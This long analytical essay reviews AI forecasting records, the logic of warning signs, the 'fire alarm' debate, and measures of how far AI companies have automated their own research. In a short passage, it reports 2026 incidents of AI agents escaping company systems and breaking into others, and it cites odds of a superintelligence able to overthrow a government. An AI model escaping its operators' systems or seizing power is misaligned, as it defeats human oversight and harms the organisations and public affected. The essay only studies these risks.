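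The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over a thousand AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a wide gap between difficult problems with known answers and problems nobody had solved.

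Todd says many of his forecasts were too low because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster AI progress since 2024 would last. He often predicted something halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the faster pace continued. Many other people's errors probably have the same explanation, so the long list of underestimates likely reflects far fewer separate mistakes. If dozens of forecasters assume that a recent speed-up will fade, and it doesn't, they will all be too low on nearly every test because of one shared assumption.

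The Forecasting Research Institute's panel should eventually show whether forecasters have stopped underestimating AI progress. It regularly questions more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that when the groups disagree about AI research, experts tend to expect more progress. Judging by the record so far, the experts are more likely to be right.

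### Forecasts that were too high

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression. It tracks twelve well-known predictions, five of which had been settled by August. Only the prediction of an Olympiad medal came true. The four failures were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon be writing 90% of code.

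The site deliberately collects the most prominent predictions, and bold claims with short deadlines get more attention than careful ones. At least one of the failed predictions came true late, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The two records are compatible because they cover different kinds of forecast: typical ones, which have underestimated what AI can do, and famous ones, which have often been too early.

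Outside capabilities and revenue, the errors have no consistent direction. Forecasters expected more propaganda, public concern and chip factories than there have been. Most of them correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth by now.

Extrapolating trends has worked reasonably well when a trend existed and the forecaster picked the right one. It helped little with the Olympiad, because hardly anyone had been measuring AI on problems of that kind. It also can't produce the sort of prediction that makes Kokotajlo's 2021 story impressive, such as that models would improve by running for longer before they answer. But Kokotajlo relied on trends too, taking the figures for the falling cost of training from Cotra's work and using the story to ask what people would do with the cheaper models.

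### What makes forecasts hard to grade

*AI 2027* predicted that AI systems would "function more like employees" in 2025, and the AI Futures Project graded the passage as fairly accurate. AI Forecast Ledger marked Altman's very similar prediction as a failure. Both graders judged the same agents in the same year, but the wording of the predictions doesn't specify how many companies have to use the agents or how much work the agents have to do without help.

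Measured accuracy also depends on how partial successes are scored. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the following year, has graded 69 of its predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits count as misses and 57% if each counts as half a hit.

Hindsight makes vague forecasts look better. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote of Kokotajlo's 2021 story that "he got it all right", before listing several things it got wrong. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he had an interest in Kokotajlo's reputation. Kokotajlo has been more cautious, and told Collier that his predictions about chip factories weren't quantitative enough to judge properly.

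People also remember Kokotajlo's 2021 story because so much of it came true. If fifty people had written equally detailed stories that year, one of them might have done this well by luck. Hardly anyone else wrote one, which makes luck a less likely explanation but also leaves very little to compare his story with. Kokotajlo anticipated the complaint that reality would differ from his story, and asked critics to produce a better one that they had written in 2021.

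Some forecasting questions produce answers that are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its first report on the panel because it had treated the answers to one question as the panellists' own probabilities of each outcome. The question had actually asked them to predict what other panellists would later conclude about AI progress.

### What would follow if AI research sped up

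The most useful forecasts about the period before transformative AI are conditional ones, which predict what will happen if AI research accelerates. METR (2025) ran a pilot study of these forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, using eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters.

They first estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The study measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms are twice as efficient, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it had been growing tenfold a year, for example, it would have to grow a thousandfold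 a year, rather than thirtyfold.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups then forecast again, supposing that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%, so this result would remove most of the disagreement. Beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would have changed the forecasts little, because many participants already expected it by 2027.

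The groups still disagreed widely about the consequences. Both estimated the probability of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed that progress had become three or ten times as fast, but the gap didn't close. Most experts took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI could do almost anything a person can. The superforecasters were divided about that and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

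The study had so few participants, and some of their estimates differed by such large factors (hundreds or more), that the medians could easily have been different. Still, the study separates two disagreements that people often conflate, one about whether research will accelerate and one about what acceleration would do to the world. Better tests of AI could largely settle the first but would do much less to settle the second, which covers most of what anyone would want to know about the period before transformative AI.

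It will also be hard to tell who is good at conditional forecasts. A forecast of what happens if AI progress triples in speed can be checked only if it does triple, and by then the answer may come too late to use. AI may not help much either. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges.

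### Whether forecasts get worse as a jump approaches

Kokotajlo told Collier that how far ahead a forecast looks is better measured in technological changes than in years. His 2021 story had to cover the changes from models that predict text to chatbots, then to models that reason in writing, then to agents. *AI 2027* covers less time but more changes, including large organisations of AI agents, models that learn continuously, new designs and an intelligence explosion. If he is right, forecasts will get worse as progress speeds up, even if forecasters are just as skilful, because each year will contain more changes.

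Kokotajlo's own group has revised its forecasts quickly. Its dates got later during 2025, and at the end of that year Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved that median to mid-2028 because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. By August 2026 it was November 2027, about two years earlier than it had been eight months before.

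In the autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this below 4%. All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

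One would expect this if forecasts break down near a jump, but it is only one case. A forecaster who makes many predictions should occasionally see an event they gave a 4% chance. METR's estimate is also rough, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. If it were near the low end of that range, the model would have been much less wrong.

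A forecasting error of the same size matters more as the event gets closer. In 2021, moving the predicted date from 2029 to 2027 would still have left six years to prepare, but at the end of 2026 it leaves about one.

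## What makes something a warning sign, and why people may not act on one

If forecasts get worse as a decisive capability jump approaches, people will have to rely more on what they can see at the time. A warning sign is an observation that is much more likely if a jump is near than if it isn't. If chatbots write poems about wanting to be free as often ten years before a jump as one year before, such a poem is no evidence that a jump is near, however unsettling it is.

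### How far a sign should move a forecast

Suppose you think there is a 5% chance of a jump in the coming year, and that a certain sign appears in 80% of the years just before a jump and in 20% of ordinary years. Now imagine 1,000 worlds like ours, each at the start of such a year. A jump is coming in 50 of them, and the sign appears in 40 of those. It also appears in 190 of the other 950. Of the 230 worlds that see the sign, 40 are about to have a jump, which is about 17%. As a formula, the new probability is

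(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 0.17.

The sign is four times as likely before a jump as in an ordinary year, so seeing it raises the odds of a jump from 1:19 to 4:19, or about 17%. If the year passes without the sign, the probability of a jump falls to 1.3%.

In this example, a jump follows the sign only about one time in six, even though the sign appears before four jumps in five. To raise the probability of a jump from 5% to 50%, a sign would have to be 19 times as likely in a year before a jump as in an ordinary year. A sign that appears in 80% of pre-jump years could therefore appear in only about 4% of ordinary ones. Two signs that each multiply the odds by four would together raise the probability from 5% to about 46%, but only if they are independent. If the same new model makes AI better at both programming and mathematics, the second improvement adds little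 evidence to the first.

Nobody can look up the 80% or the 20%, because there has never been a jump. The second figure is easier to estimate, since people can count how often something like the sign has appeared without a jump following. Changing the 20% to 40% lowers the answer from 17% to under 10%, while changing it to 10% raises the answer to 30%.

A sign can be worth acting on even if it is probably a false alarm. If a harm would be ten times as bad as the precaution that would prevent it, the precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of that harm is above 10%. A sign that raised the chance from 5% to 17% would then change the decision.

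### Lead time, visibility and manipulation

A sign also has to come early enough for people to act on it. A reliable sign that appeared a week before a jump might allow a company to stop a training run, but no parliament could pass a law in that time. The most reliable signs are likely to come late. AI that can do all of its developer's research would be strong evidence that a jump is near, but it might appear only months before the jump. Signs that appear years ahead are usually consistent with many futures in which no jump follows.

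The people who need to respond must also be able to see the sign. METR's researchers spent three months inside Anthropic before estimating how much its work had sped up, and few outsiders get that kind of access. If only a company's staff can see a sign, the public depends on them to report it.

Finally, a good sign is hard to fake or hide. An AI company may want to exaggerate its progress to investors and play it down to regulators. Even an honest company can make a sign less informative by aiming for it, because a milestone reached through targeted work is weaker evidence of general progress than one reached as a by-product of other work. Yudkowsky describes a conference panel on which the speakers were reluctant to name anything AI couldn't do within two years. He jokes that they knew Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, was present and might have it done.

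### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay on fire alarms is about how people respond after seeing a warning sign. It starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. In five of the eight groups of three real participants, nobody reported it.

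Yudkowsky thinks people may not act on a warning sign because nobody wants to look panicky. Everyone tries to appear calm while checking how the others are reacting, and the others are doing the same. He thinks visible smoke is a more reliable sign of fire than a ringing alarm, because most alarms are false. People still leave when an alarm rings, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it and nobody will look foolish for going.

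In Yudkowsky's view, people who want to put off AI safety work until advanced AI is closer are waiting for such an alarm. He gives several reasons why it won't come.

Inventors often don't know how close they are. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Everyone else knew less than they did. A technology arrives when the best-informed group can build it, so a typical researcher who can't see how to do it can infer little about when someone else will.

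Researchers also predict future progress from how hard their work is now. Yudkowsky estimates that one graduate student can do in a week anything that the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. But companies pay their best researchers to attempt what is barely possible, so those researchers will always find their work difficult, and anyone waiting for it to feel easy will still be waiting when transformative AI arrives.

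People can also disagree about what each achievement shows. Nobody knows in advance which tasks need general intelligence and which can be done without it. AI will tend to master the second kind first, so each success is partly a discovery that the task was easier than people thought. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, for example, researchers learned more about chess than about how close they were to human-level AI.

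Yudkowsky concludes that only a working human-level AI will get everyone to agree that it is time to act, so there will be no such agreement ten, five or two years beforehand. He suggests that people who feel too uncertain to act imagine that everyone else gave the same probability as they do and thought it right to act on it. If they would then feel comfortable acting, the probability isn't the reason they are holding back.

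### Checking the experiment and the history

Yudkowsky reports the experiment accurately. A psychology course text from Lumen Learning also reports that 75% of people on their own reported the smoke, all within four minutes. By then, someone had reported it in only 12% of the groups, or one of the eight. The text adds that people on their own noticed the smoke after about five seconds, while in the groups it took more than twenty seconds for anyone to notice, so part of the delay had nothing to do with embarrassment. Eight groups is a small sample, but the effect is too large to be chance. If three people each had an independent 75% chance of reporting the smoke, someone would have reported it in 98% of groups.

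It is less clear why they sat there. *Beyond Fire Alarms* (Grace, 2021) quotes the psychologists' account of what the participants said afterwards. Those who hadn't reported the smoke said they had decided, correctly, that it wasn't a fire. They explained it as steam, air-conditioning vapour or a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly, and didn't describe themselves as frightened and embarrassed. People don't always know their own motives, so this doesn't refute Yudkowsky, but they may simply have taken the others' calm as evidence that there was no fire.

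Bystanders behave better in some real emergencies. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings of public conflicts in three places, in which at least one bystander stepped in about 90% of the time, and more often when more people were there. The presence of others could still hold each person back. If a lone witness steps in 60% of the time, and each of five witnesses only 25% of the time, the chance that somebody helps is still higher with five, at 76%. But groups in the smoke experiment did worse than individuals even when one report was enough. The most likely reason is that anyone can recognise a fight, whereas the smoke was ambiguous, as evidence about AI tends to be.

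The historical examples are also real, but they support a weaker conclusion than the one Yudkowsky draws. The Wright story comes from Wilbur himself, who told it in a 1908 speech, after the brothers had flown and the story had become amusing. Fermi's 90% comes from Szilard, who recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, said he meant ten per cent. The physicist Isidor Rabi answered that ten per cent isn't remote if we may die of it. Szilard had taken chain reactions seriously since 1933, so at least one expert expected this development. Yudkowsky would say that nobody could have known to listen to Szilard, but that is a different problem from a lack of warning signs.

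Long estimates can also turn out wrong even when the reasoning behind them was sound. If you roll a twenty-sided die until you get a 1, then before each roll, including the last, you should expect to need twenty more on average. Similarly, if flight depended on an insight that could come in any year, "probably decades" might have been a fair estimate right up until the insight came, though it would have been a mistake to feel sure of it.

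In a survey led by Grace, one group of AI researchers gave a median of 121 years until machines could do every occupation, and another gave a median of 44 years until machines could do every task. Yudkowsky takes the gap to mean that people were making the numbers up. But the first group had just estimated when several particular jobs would be automated, each harder than the last, which may have pushed their final answer later. The answers were unstable, but that doesn't show that nobody had thought about the question.

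### How alarms work

Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, agrees that embarrassment makes people less cautious but doubts that fire alarms remove that embarrassment. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and left readily when someone in a vest told them to.

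Grace thinks fire alarms mostly wake people or alert those who haven't noticed a fire. Alarms also tell people to leave, so they don't have to judge for themselves, and give a nervous person something to point to, since "The alarm is ringing" is easier to say than "I think I smell smoke". None of this requires convincing everyone at the same moment. In 2021 Grace thought there was already plenty of evidence of this kind about AI risk, including a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction.

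Grace expects concern to build up in steps. For example, someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, a second person agrees, and a third goes to look. Each person who speaks up makes it less embarrassing for the next. Scientists' worries about the ozone layer and recombinant DNA spread roughly like this, with no single event that convinced everyone. Grace therefore argues that people should keep judging the evidence, rather than either act immediately or wait for ever, and allow for the fact that everyone around them is probably acting a little too calm.

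This is a more realistic picture of how people come to worry about things, but the process is slow. Chemists first warned about the ozone layer in 1974, and governments signed a treaty to protect it in 1987. Such a process could work for AI if the signs started more than a decade before transformative AI, but not if most of them came in the final year. Grace concedes that the process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge".

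Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. Someone decided long before any fire how much smoke should set one off and what everyone should do when they heard it. People who write such rules when there is no emergency can be cautious without looking frightened. A government or company could do the same for AI by choosing a measurable threshold and committing in advance to a response. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument that no development will be alarming enough to bring about agreement by itself, though someone would still have to agree to the rule.

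### Choosing canaries

In 2020 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued that AI would give warning signs and that people could wait for them before worrying about superintelligence. He called these signs canaries, after the birds coal miners carried because bad air affected them first. His candidates included AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but only within areas their operators have chosen. Whether that sign has appeared depends on what "fully" means, which is the kind of argument Yudkowsky predicted.

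Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a more systematic way to choose warning signs, which they call canaries. Experts from many fields list the milestones on the way to some event, for example by saying what today's methods can't do. They then draw a diagram with an arrow from each milestone to any others it would help with. The canaries are milestones with many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks that everything beyond them depends on.

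As an illustration, Cremer and Whittlestone applied this to AI that matches an average adult at economically useful tasks. They took the limitations that 25 experts had named in interviews and drew the arrows themselves. This gave three candidates: representing a situation as separate parts that can be recombined, storing and reusing memories flexibly, and reasoning about things that can't be seen, such as other people's intentions.

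The diagrams make experts' assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them. But the three candidates are hard to observe. Anyone can check whether an AI has won a medal, but researchers could argue for years about whether it has flexible memory. A bottleneck is also more useful as a sign before AI gets past it than afterwards. If a jump can't happen without flexible memory, then no jump is near as long as AI lacks it. Once AI has it, the sign can't show whether the jump is one year away or thirty.

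Cremer and Whittlestone admit that the method assumes a delay between a canary and the development it warns of, and that this delay might be short. They would rather monitor too many canaries than miss one. They also warn that a good map of the milestones could help researchers reach them sooner.

### Whether the last stage will be clearer

Some people hope that there will be less confusion shortly before transformative AI arrives, because the systems will be more capable, their developers will know roughly what remains to be done, and examples of dangerous behaviour will have replaced theoretical arguments.

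Yudkowsky has partly granted this. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a transcript from September 2021, he talks about "the last months", when it is really obvious that a system will scale up to general intelligence. He objects that this would be too late, because if companies start keeping their methods secret only then, rivals will already have almost everything they need and could catch up in about three months.

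In a passage quoted in the same transcript, Soares describes three stages in a technology's approach. When the technology is very far off, experts can point to specific things that stand in the way. In the next stage they can't, and although no project seems about to succeed, it wouldn't be shocking to learn that one was. In the last stage, an observer knows of a project on the brink. Soares thought AI had already entered the middle stage, which could last two years or twenty. His account implies that the last stage looks different from the middle one, at least to people who know about the leading project.

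### The milestones so far

AI has now passed most of the milestones that people once proposed as alarms. Chess came first, in 1997. Before 2016, some people expected AI to master Go, a board game much harder for computers, only shortly before the end. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues recall in *The Problem* (2025) that within a year AI went from never beating the weakest professionals in a match to never losing to the best. Yudkowsky thought this was more informative than chess because the methods were more general, but the world carried on much as before.

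In 2017, Yudkowsky imagined that in the last years before human-level AI, sceptics would still be pointing out that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation. AI systems now do both. They won Olympiad gold in 2025, which most forecasters had thought very unlikely, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

People reacted to these results partly by changing their view of the task, as Yudkowsky had expected. On *The Joy of Why* (Levin and Strogatz, 2026), a podcast recorded at the International Congress of Mathematicians, the discussion turned to what mathematicians value about mathematics. Ord wrote that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Ord may be right, but that is a much higher standard than anyone proposed in 1997.

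The idea that each task just had a short cut is less convincing than it was. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas the systems that converse, write programs and prove theorems are mostly versions of one kind of general-purpose model. A sceptic now has to suppose that a single short cut works for a wide range of tasks.

### Who changed their minds

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is a useful case because he had been a prominent sceptic about how soon AI could replace office workers. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

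He says he was persuaded gradually, over three months of arguing with people and watching AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they were settling problems that had defeated experts for decades. He accepts Ord's point about powerful questions but draws the opposite lesson, because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without the ability to ask them. He also thinks this ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method makes a model better, so they could make a lot of progress by patiently trying combinations of known ideas.

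In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) reports that a reader who uses AI at work replied, "this is not what I am seeing at all". This is close to the reasoning Yudkowsky described in 2017, in which people judge how near advanced AI is by how their own job feels. The reader's experience is some evidence, but it concerns released products in one workplace, and the question is what the leading companies can do internally.

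Christiano has moved even further. He once expected a gradual takeoff that would be obvious in the economy years in advance. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down.

Many others shortened their forecasts in November after METR reported on Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complains that they should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already said similar things about their own pace. Anyone who believed the companies should have expected METR's result and hardly reacted to it. But people had good reason to discount what companies say about themselves, and they could cite METR's report without relying on the companies or on their own judgement. Grace would say that alarms ordinarily serve this purpose.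 Mowshowitz also thinks some people have now overreacted by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

Others changed their forecasts less. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the economist Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is still 2040. They agreed that the world needs a serious plan in either case, so people can agree to prepare without agreeing on a date.

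Many people outside this circle are unmoved. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes attending a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx and asking why campaigners against data centres have so little to do with people who fear extinction. The audience laughed. Marx has called the apocalyptic scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that advertises AI companies' products and distracts from more ordinary harms. Wennerberg thinks the researchers are sincere but partly to blame. One mentioned the chance of human extinction as if it were a fun fact, and another buried it under paragraphs of qualifications.

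### Whether anything has worked as an alarm

*ai fire alarm scenarios*, a post that tries to estimate the probability of a fire alarm for AI, defines one roughly as something that makes 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than the writer Brian Christian did at the time. By that standard there hasn't been one. The closest thing may be a single-sentence statement from 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom Bensinger and colleagues call the three most cited living scientists in the field. The statement made the worry respectable, but it didn't specify how near the danger was or what anyone should do. Two years later, Bensinger and colleagues still thought that AI had caught governments and voters unprepared.

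Yudkowsky's main prediction has held up, but he was too pessimistic about what people would feel able to say. He expected that even very near the end, it might be barely acceptable to suggest that human-level AI was ten or fifteen years away. Well-known researchers now openly discuss it arriving in one or two years, and some company employees publicly give substantial odds that AI will kill everyone. Among people who follow AI closely, the fear of looking foolish seems to have mostly gone, though they still disagree about the evidence and what to do.

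*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) lists a series of incidents from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents escaped from company systems and broke into others. These looked like obvious warning signs, but executives at leading AI companies apparently expect that it will take something worse to bring about regulation. *The Clause That Can’t Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays a report by the news site Axios that these executives believe no regulation can pass now, and are preparing for the rules that politicians will want after a catastrophe, most likely a large cyberattack.

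Something like a real alarm may have just gone off in one narrow field, cryptography. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that in early December three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency, issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography. Eight large companies, among them Apple, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, joined the government in urging everyone to switch quickly to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. It is too soon to know how many people will do it. But the warning has the features that Grace found in real alarms, since it comes from recognised authorities and tells people what to do. People can act on it without first forming an opinion about superintelligence. Standards bodies had also already published the replacement methods, while nothing comparable is ready for AI as a whole.

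## Signs inside AI companies and in capability tests

The first people to see a decisive capability jump coming will probably be the staff of the company that produces it. They use each new model before anyone else does, and AI research is likely to be among the first kinds of work it takes over. Much of that research consists of writing programs, running them and comparing scores, which a computer can do quickly and check easily. AI companies also know this work better than any other. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had built an automated "research intern" by September, which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

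Automated research would also be the driver of an intelligence explosion, so measuring it is closer to measuring the cause than tracking employment or economic output is.

Public scores on tests of AI capability don't show how much of a company's research AI is doing. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed more than a dozen metrics that companies could track instead. They warned that each metric is flawed in a different way and that people should read several together. Anthropic published such figures in June and September, and OpenAI did in September.

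### Code written by AI

The simplest measure is the share of new code that AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026 Claude, the company's AI system, wrote more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's own programs. Before February 2025, when the company released an early version of its coding agent, the share was in the low single digits. The amount of code each engineer added per day hardly changed from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was adding eight times as much as in 2024.

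Claude could write four-fifths of the code without replacing any of the work engineers used to do. An engineer who wrote as much code as before and had Claude write seven times that amount would show an eightfold rise in output and a Claude share of 87.5%. Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this, but Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid for that, so counting the fixes as four years of saved labour exaggerates the speed-up.

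Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines of code, not their quality. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human-written code in late 2025 but is now about as good.

The share of code written by AI is no longer much use as a warning sign. It can't rise above 100%, so it would look nearly the same whether a company was one year or ten years from a jump.

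### Work that AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that covers the rest of the research process. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how the company built it. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude looked into how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then graded the tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely by itself. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises.

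Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. By August, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of it fully autonomously.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may overstate Claude's improvement, because a task counts towards this figure only once it reaches AL4. If many tasks were just short of that level in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have raised many of them to AL4 at once. Claude also did the grading, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the result. The tasks came from written records, which probably capture debugging better than they capture conversations about what to try next.

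By extending the curve, Todd projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. The curve first rose above zero this year, so there is too little data to know its shape.

OpenAI counts the hours its agents work. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. With an eight-hour workday, that is about 25 hours of agent time per human workday, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher. These hours count equally whether or not they lead to a discovery.

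OpenAI therefore also measured the agents' success rates, which generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People at both companies still decide what the research is for.

### Speed-ups that researchers report

Companies also ask their researchers how much AI helps. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. A few months earlier, users who relied heavily on Claude Opus 4.5 had reported a median of two times and a mean of over three times. *wunan's shortform* quotes these figures, and a METR researcher suspects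 there that they were inflated.

There are good reasons to doubt people's estimates of how much AI helps them. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 19% slower. AI has improved enormously since then, but people may be no better at judging its effect on them. METR (2026) later surveyed technical workers and asked separately about speed (how much less time a task takes) and value (how much more useful work gets done). The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed, but only 1.4 to 2 for value. People who can do a task in a third of the time may choose tasks that weren't worth doing before, so a company that asks only about speed will overestimate how much more useful work gets done.

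An experiment would be better than a survey, but experiments have become harder to run. METR took tasks that programmers had planned to do and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In a follow-up study, METR (2026) found that some programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. If those are the tasks on which AI helps most, the experiment will underestimate how much it helps.

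### Time horizons

METR mainly measures a model's time horizon as the length of task at which it would succeed half the time. The horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Anthropic estimates that the horizon has recently doubled about every four months, down from every seven. The online post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that it grows tenfold a year, or doubles about every three and a half months. Its best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, although it allowed for the opposite.

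A model with a twelve-hour horizon can't be left alone for twelve hours, because it fails half the time on tasks of that length and someone has to check everything it does. At an 80% success rate the horizons are much shorter. The best model's was 70 minutes when *Measuring AI R&D Automation* came out, and AI reached three hours in April. The test tasks are also tidier than most real work, since each needs a clear goal and a way to score the answer.

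A more serious problem is that the test is running out of hard tasks. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what it could measure without new tasks. To measure a horizon of a month, METR would need many tasks that take experts weeks or months, and would have to pay experts to do them. By the time it had the results, the model might be out of date. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

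This makes the time horizon a poor short-range warning sign, although it showed years ahead that AI was on course to do long tasks. It is least precise now, when the difference between a week and three months would matter most.

### Capability indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of this by combining many tests. It assigns each model an ability and each test a difficulty, and assumes that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability increases relative to the test's difficulty. The index can therefore compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests they did take. When AI masters one test, harder ones extend the scale. Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI, which also includes models it hasn't released.

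METR estimates that the AECI capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But a point on the index has no natural meaning, unlike an hour or a dollar. The scale was chosen partly because past progress forms a fairly straight line on it, and another reasonable scale could give a different ratio. Companies can also tune their models to the kinds of tests in the index, and Anthropic's models are getting close to full marks on many of those tests, which leaves few questions that can distinguish the newest models.

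### Spending on people and on computers

The capital share is the proportion of research spending that goes on computers and other equipment rather than people. It should rise if AI is replacing researchers, and it would be the hardest indicator to fake. Chan, Padarath and colleagues think companies could track it fairly easily and report it to governments in confidence, perhaps as a total for the whole industry.

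The capital share can rise for reasons other than automation. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on researchers and $4 billion on computing, a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its computing budget to run bigger experiments and automates nothing, the share rises to 89%. If it instead replaces half its researchers with AI and spends the savings on running the AI, the share rises to 90%. An observer would need to know what the computers were doing to tell these two cases apart.

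Neither Anthropic's three published measures nor OpenAI's report includes the capital share, but OpenAI does report how much AI its researchers use. In mid-August, its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year, respectively. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but the AI used by its heaviest users may already cost more than many researchers' salaries.

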